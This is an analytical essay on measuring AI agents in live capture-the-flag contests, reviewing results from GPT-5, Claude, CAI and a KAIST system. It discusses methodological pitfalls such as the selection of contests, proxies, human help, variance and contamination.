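Triple Flavor, from snakeCTF, encrypts data in three layers, each with its own five-character key. Trying every combination of the three keys would take about 2^78 operations. GPT-5 chose an input that made the first layer cancel out, then used a meet-in-the-middle attack on the other two. It stored the results of all 60 million possible keys for one layer and looked for a match among the results for the other, which cut the work to roughly 2^28 operations. Cryptographers have known this kind of attack since the 1970s, and human players know it too, so GPT-5 had no unfair advantage. The solve is better evidence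 that GPT-5 can recognise and combine known methods than that it can invent new ones.

Teams can also share solutions during a contest, by trading flags privately or posting them in a public chat, and a longer contest gives them more time to do so. *Cybersecurity AI* (Mayoral-Vilches, Navarrete-Lozano and colleagues, 2025) reports that the developers of CAI, the best AI entrant at AI vs. Humans, started it on day 51 of a 64-day contest. There is no reason to think that CAI copied anything, but a contest in its eighth week gives weaker protection against shared solutions than one that has just opened.

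### From 192 events to five

Lee and colleagues built CTFusion to run agents in live contests. They chose five of the 192 online competitions that CTFtime listed for January to August 2025. The five were international, covered varied categories, ran on CTFd and had APIs that let programs fetch challenges and submit flags.

Of the 119 contests whose platform Lee and colleagues could identify, 45 used CTFd, so requiring CTFd excluded at least 74 contests. The five they chose all took place between 4 July and 18 August, which suggests that the project's timetable also mattered.

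None of the stated filters concerned difficulty or the number of competitors, but all three contests were large. CubeCTF had 375 active teams out of 1,059, UIUCTF had 642 out of 985, and SekaiCTF had 1,054 out of 2,239. Even CubeCTF, which had the fewest active teams, had almost enough to measure a solve share of 10% to within 3 percentage points. But another evaluator could apply the same filters and end up with a contest of 30 teams.

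These filters mostly select for convenience, which is reasonable for a first test of the software. But they excluded contests that run on their organisers' own systems, however good the challenges were.

### One account for six agents

Lee and colleagues wanted to test six combinations of model and agent program in each contest. Giving each combination its own account would have added six artificial teams to the scoreboard. If they had all shared one ordinary account, each agent would have seen which challenges the others had already solved.

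CTFusion avoids both problems by placing a proxy, a program that passes messages between two others, between the agents and the contest:

1. An agent requests a challenge and receives its description and files. CTFusion typically downloads each file only once for all the agents.
2. The agent works in its own isolated environment and sends a flag to the proxy.
3. If no agent has solved the challenge yet, the proxy forwards the first correct flag to the contest's server, and the shared account gets the points.
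4. When another agent finds the flag later, the proxy checks it locally and tells only that agent that it was right.

The contest therefore records at most one solve per challenge, while each agent sees only its own progress. The proxy can't check guesses until it has the correct flag, so some wrong guesses presumably still reach the live server.

The shared account gets credit for every challenge that any of the six agents solved, so it places higher on the public scoreboard than any single agent could have, and Lee and colleagues had to work out individual ranks separately. Agents might also interfere with one another if a contest gives each team only one copy of a server to attack.

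### GPT-5 in highly rated contests

Reworr and colleagues at Palisade Research chose ASIS CTF and CorCTF for their high CTFtime weights and used snakeCTF's low-weight qualifying round as a test run.

GPT-5 came 25th in the ASIS CTF qualifying round, which put it in the top 7% of the 368 active teams or the top 3.5% of the 715 registered ones. It came 49th of 474 teams at CorCTF and 43rd of 518 at snakeCTF. Reworr and colleagues give only one team total for each of those two contests. They summarise the ASIS result as beating 93% of "human experts", which is generous because a team had to solve only one challenge to count as active.

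GPT-5 solved ten challenges across the three contests, so each of its ranks depends on only a few solves. At ASIS, it was in the top three for a third of the contest before other teams overtook it.

People did part of the work, either pasting each challenge into ChatGPT with a short standard prompt or using Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. When ChatGPT's solution failed, they showed it the error message, and it corrected the mistake. The three challenges that Reworr and colleagues analyse in detail each took two requests. The people gave little help, and none of it required security expertise, but the results are for GPT-5 with a human assistant, not for an agent working alone.

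### Claude's seven competitions

Anthropic entered Claude in seven competitions between February and June 2025 and gives five reasons. Human entrants provide a baseline, the challenges are new, and contests that last for days test whether a model can keep working. The company also has too little time to improve the model during a contest. Some competitions have live opponents who adapt to what the model does.

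Those opponents appeared in two defensive contests for American college teams, in which Claude defended a network while the organisers attacked it. Claude came 10th of 28 teams in the qualifying round and 6th of 9 in the regional contest. Neither comparison is quite fair, because the attackers went easier on Claude in the qualifying round, and in the regional contest it didn't have to defend physical devices such as security cameras, as Anthropic couldn't reproduce the human teams' exact set-up.

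The invitation-only contest organised by Airbnb shows why duration matters. Claude was in fourth place after the first hour, having solved 13 of the 30 challenges, but it solved only two more in the next two days and fell to 39th.

Anthropic argues that time pressure produces an "honest snapshot" of a model's abilities. But the results also reflect mistakes by the people running the model, who started Claude late at AI vs. Humans and accidentally gave it an outdated tool in the first defensive contest. Claude's 297th place at picoCTF is the combined result of several set-ups. It progressed most slowly while a researcher was typing challenges into a chat window, and much faster once it had access to Kali Linux, an operating system with security tools installed.

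### CAI's record, as its developers report it

CAI's results come mainly from its developer, the Spanish company Alias Robotics, which sells access to the model behind it. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues give both its highest and its final position in five contests from 2025:

| Contest | Highest place | Final place | When CAI was active |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI vs. Humans | 6th | 21st (20th according to Petrov and Volkov) | 3 hours |
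| Cyber Apocalypse | 22nd | 859th | 3 hours |
| Dragos OT CTF | 1st | 6th | first 24 of 48 hours |
| Pointer Overflow | 14th | 21st | 24 hours, from day 51 of 64 |
| NeuroGrid | 1st | 1st | about 43 hours |

The developers often stopped CAI early, so its final places may understate what it could do. But its highest places overstate it, because early in a contest an agent that works on many challenges at once is ahead of teams that have only just divided up the work. That lead may not last, as Claude's two days at the Airbnb contest show.

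The Dragos contest, on industrial equipment security, is the best documented. A separate report, *Cybersecurity AI in OT* (Mayoral-Vilches, Navarrete-Lozano et al., 2025), explains that people had to fetch the challenges, submit the flags and give CAI minimal hints. CAI also used every official hint, losing points for doing so. It solved 32 of the 34 challenges, while the three leading human teams each solved 33.

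CAI reached 10,000 points 37% faster than the average of the five best human teams, but only ten minutes before the fastest of them, which took about five and a half hours. It later fell to sixth place, which its developers attribute partly to switching it off after 24 hours. The shutdown can't fully explain the fall, because CAI had solved nothing since about hour 20. The points it gave up for hints may also have mattered, since it was level with the fourth- and fifth-place teams before those deductions.

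The summary of all five contests makes stronger claims than its data support. Its conclusion lists "Rank 1" at Dragos but omits that CAI finished sixth. It also claims a 20-fold speed advantage over human teams, but bases this on a comparison with 0ca, whose entry consisted of AI agents. CAI reached 10,517 points at NeuroGrid in 64 minutes, while 0ca took more than 24 hours.

CAI's first place at NeuroGrid was also only among AI teams. Human-only teams attempted the same challenges on a separate scoreboard, and Help Net Security reports that the best of them solved all 36, while the best AI team solved 32. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues conclude that jeopardy contests are obsolete and that the field should move to attack-defence. Their results show that an agent could solve most challenges in several contests very quickly, but in 2025 the best people still did better on the hardest ones.

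### An AI guest at Codegate 2026

More recently, in July 2026, an "AI hacker" competed in the final of Codegate, an international contest in Seoul. KAIST, the Korean university where Lee and colleagues work, had built it with the contest's organisers. It competed as a guest, ineligible for prizes, against 20 teams, most of which had qualified online. It received no human help, according to a report from the event by 김 (2026), *KAIST AI해커 7위...수시로 순위 변경*.

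The AI ranked 18th an hour after the start and seventh three hours later. It briefly climbed higher than that, but finished the 24-hour contest in 18th place. 김 (2026), in *'코드게이트 2026' 성료...일본팀 일반부 우승*, reports that it came second in the junior contest, for people under 19 playing alone. The same system can therefore look outstanding or mediocre at the same event, depending on the people it competes against.

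A contest official said that many teams had already solved challenges but had not yet submitted the flags, so the seventh-place ranking was probably too high. Holding flags back also makes first solve times unreliable, because they record when a team submitted its flag, which may be hours after the team found it.

The AI's opponents may have used AI themselves. 유 (2026) reports in *해킹대회 첫 출전한 'AI해커' 성적표 18위···사람 넘기엔 아직* that skill at combining several AI models decided who won. The AI's 18th place therefore partly reflects how an AI working alone compares with experts using AI.

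### A test that nobody can repeat

A live contest takes place only once. The evaluator can't rerun it if an agent crashes, starts late or makes an unlucky early choice, or when a later model needs testing.

CTFusion's results show how much rankings can change from one event to the next. The table shows where each combination would have placed in the three contests for which Lee and colleagues report ranks. A dash means the combination solved nothing.

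| Model and agent program | CubeCTF (375 active teams) | UIUCTF (642) | SekaiCTF (1,054) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1, EnIGMA | 163rd | 335th | 651st |
| GPT-4.1, D-CIPHER | 180th | 535th | – |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, EnIGMA | – | 642nd | – |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, D-CIPHER | 90th | 535th | – |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, EnIGMA | – | 462nd | – |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, D-CIPHER | 180th | 462nd | – |

Claude with D-CIPHER was the best of the six at CubeCTF, in the top 24% of active teams. Three weeks later, at UIUCTF, it was in the top 83%. An evaluator who had entered it in only one of these contests could have reached a very different conclusion about it depending on which one they chose.

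Combining events helps, but still gives too little data to compare agents reliably. Across all five contests, the best combination solved 17 of 176 challenges and the weakest solved nine. A gap that large between two equally good agents would arise by chance about one time in ten. The researchers say they couldn't repeat the runs often enough to calculate reliable confidence intervals. The schedule left too little time. SekaiCTF had 37 challenges, so six combinations with three attempts each could need up to 666 attempts in 48 hours, and a second contest ran the same weekend.

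Evaluators can prevent some variation by settling on the software, spending limit, stopping time and permitted human help before the contest opens, and they can publish these choices with the result. They should also report every contest they enter, since publishing only the best three results out of ten would make an agent look better than it is.

### Organisers' rules and human players

Organisers decide whether an AI can take part and under what conditions, and they can change those conditions each year. In 2026, HFCTF, the on-site contest at a large Canadian security event, introduced separate scoreboards for players with and without AI. *A Look Back on HFCTF 2026 and Where Are We Headed* (dax, 2026), written by the leader of the team that runs the contest, explains the results.

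Twice as many players signed up for the No-AI contest as for the AI one. The No-AI players no longer felt they had to use agents to keep up, and feedback was very positive. But the organisers had to police AI use, and some of the volunteers who designed challenges were uncomfortable questioning teams about possible cheating.

This format is useful to evaluators because both groups attempted the same new challenges and the organisers could watch the players in person. Its main weakness is its small size. Fewer than 250 people attended, so the No-AI contest had at most about 165 players and even fewer teams.

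The evaluator would also need to record solves instead of points, because the organisers raised the value of some flags mid-event when fewer teams than expected had solved them. First-solve times would be unreliable too. Players complained that first-solve bonuses depended on who happened to open a challenge first, which is plausible with 139 challenges and so few people.

HFCTF plans to keep using the same challenges for humans and AI but let designers add variations to the AI version. Some AI teams wanted more "AI traps" (features intended to mislead agents), while others found the existing ones annoying. If designers add traps only for AI teams, humans and AI will no longer be compared on the same task.

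An AI entrant can also affect people who never agreed to compete with one. It takes a place on the scoreboard, and if challenges lose points each time they are solved, its solves reduce the points human teams get for the same challenges. Lee and colleagues limited this harm by using one account, and Codegate limited it by making its AI guest ineligible for prizes. Asking the organisers first seems a reasonable minimum, and they may also share data that isn't on the public scoreboard.

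### After the contest ends

After a contest ends, its challenges can become a static benchmark. The evaluator saves the files and server software, checks that the challenges still work, and records the solve shares and first solve times. Models that can search the web may then find published solutions, and models trained on later data may have already seen them. Evaluators also publish solutions themselves. Reworr and colleagues put the full transcripts of GPT-5's solutions on GitHub, which lets others check the results but also gives future models another source of answers.

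It is best to save everything while the contest is running. When Lee and colleagues looked back at the 192 events of 2025, they couldn't determine which platform 73 of them had used, because the servers had gone offline or access was restricted.

To compare models that entered different contests, an evaluator could also give each of them the same private set of reference challenges. The calculation uses log-odds, which turn a success rate p into

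L(p) = ln(p / (1 − p))

Suppose model X solves 40% of a spring contest and 50% of the reference set, while model Y solves 40% of an autumn contest and 70% of the reference set. On the reference set, Y is ahead by L(70%) − L(50%), or about 0.85. If Y has the same advantage over X on contest challenges, the autumn contest was harder, and Y would have solved about 61% of the spring one.

Comparing the difficulty of two contests takes many challenges. With 40 in each contest and 40 in the reference set, an estimated difference of 0.85 has a standard error of about 0.65, so the contests could easily have been equally hard. With 100 in each, the standard error falls to about 0.41, which is just small enough to distinguish 0.85 from zero.

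Another possible explanation for Y's results is that the reference challenges leaked into its training data, in which case Y is no better than X and the contests were equally hard. The evaluator can check by running one unchanged older model in both contests. If that model does equally well in each, the autumn contest probably wasn't harder, and a leak becomes the more likely explanation.

That older model has to remain available, and companies can retire their closed models. Lee and colleagues had to leave Claude 3.5 Sonnet out of one of their later experiments because Anthropic had retired it. An open-weight model is safer because the evaluator can keep a copy. The older model must also be reasonably capable. If it solves two challenges out of 40 in one contest and one in the next, the evaluator learns almost nothing about which contest was harder.
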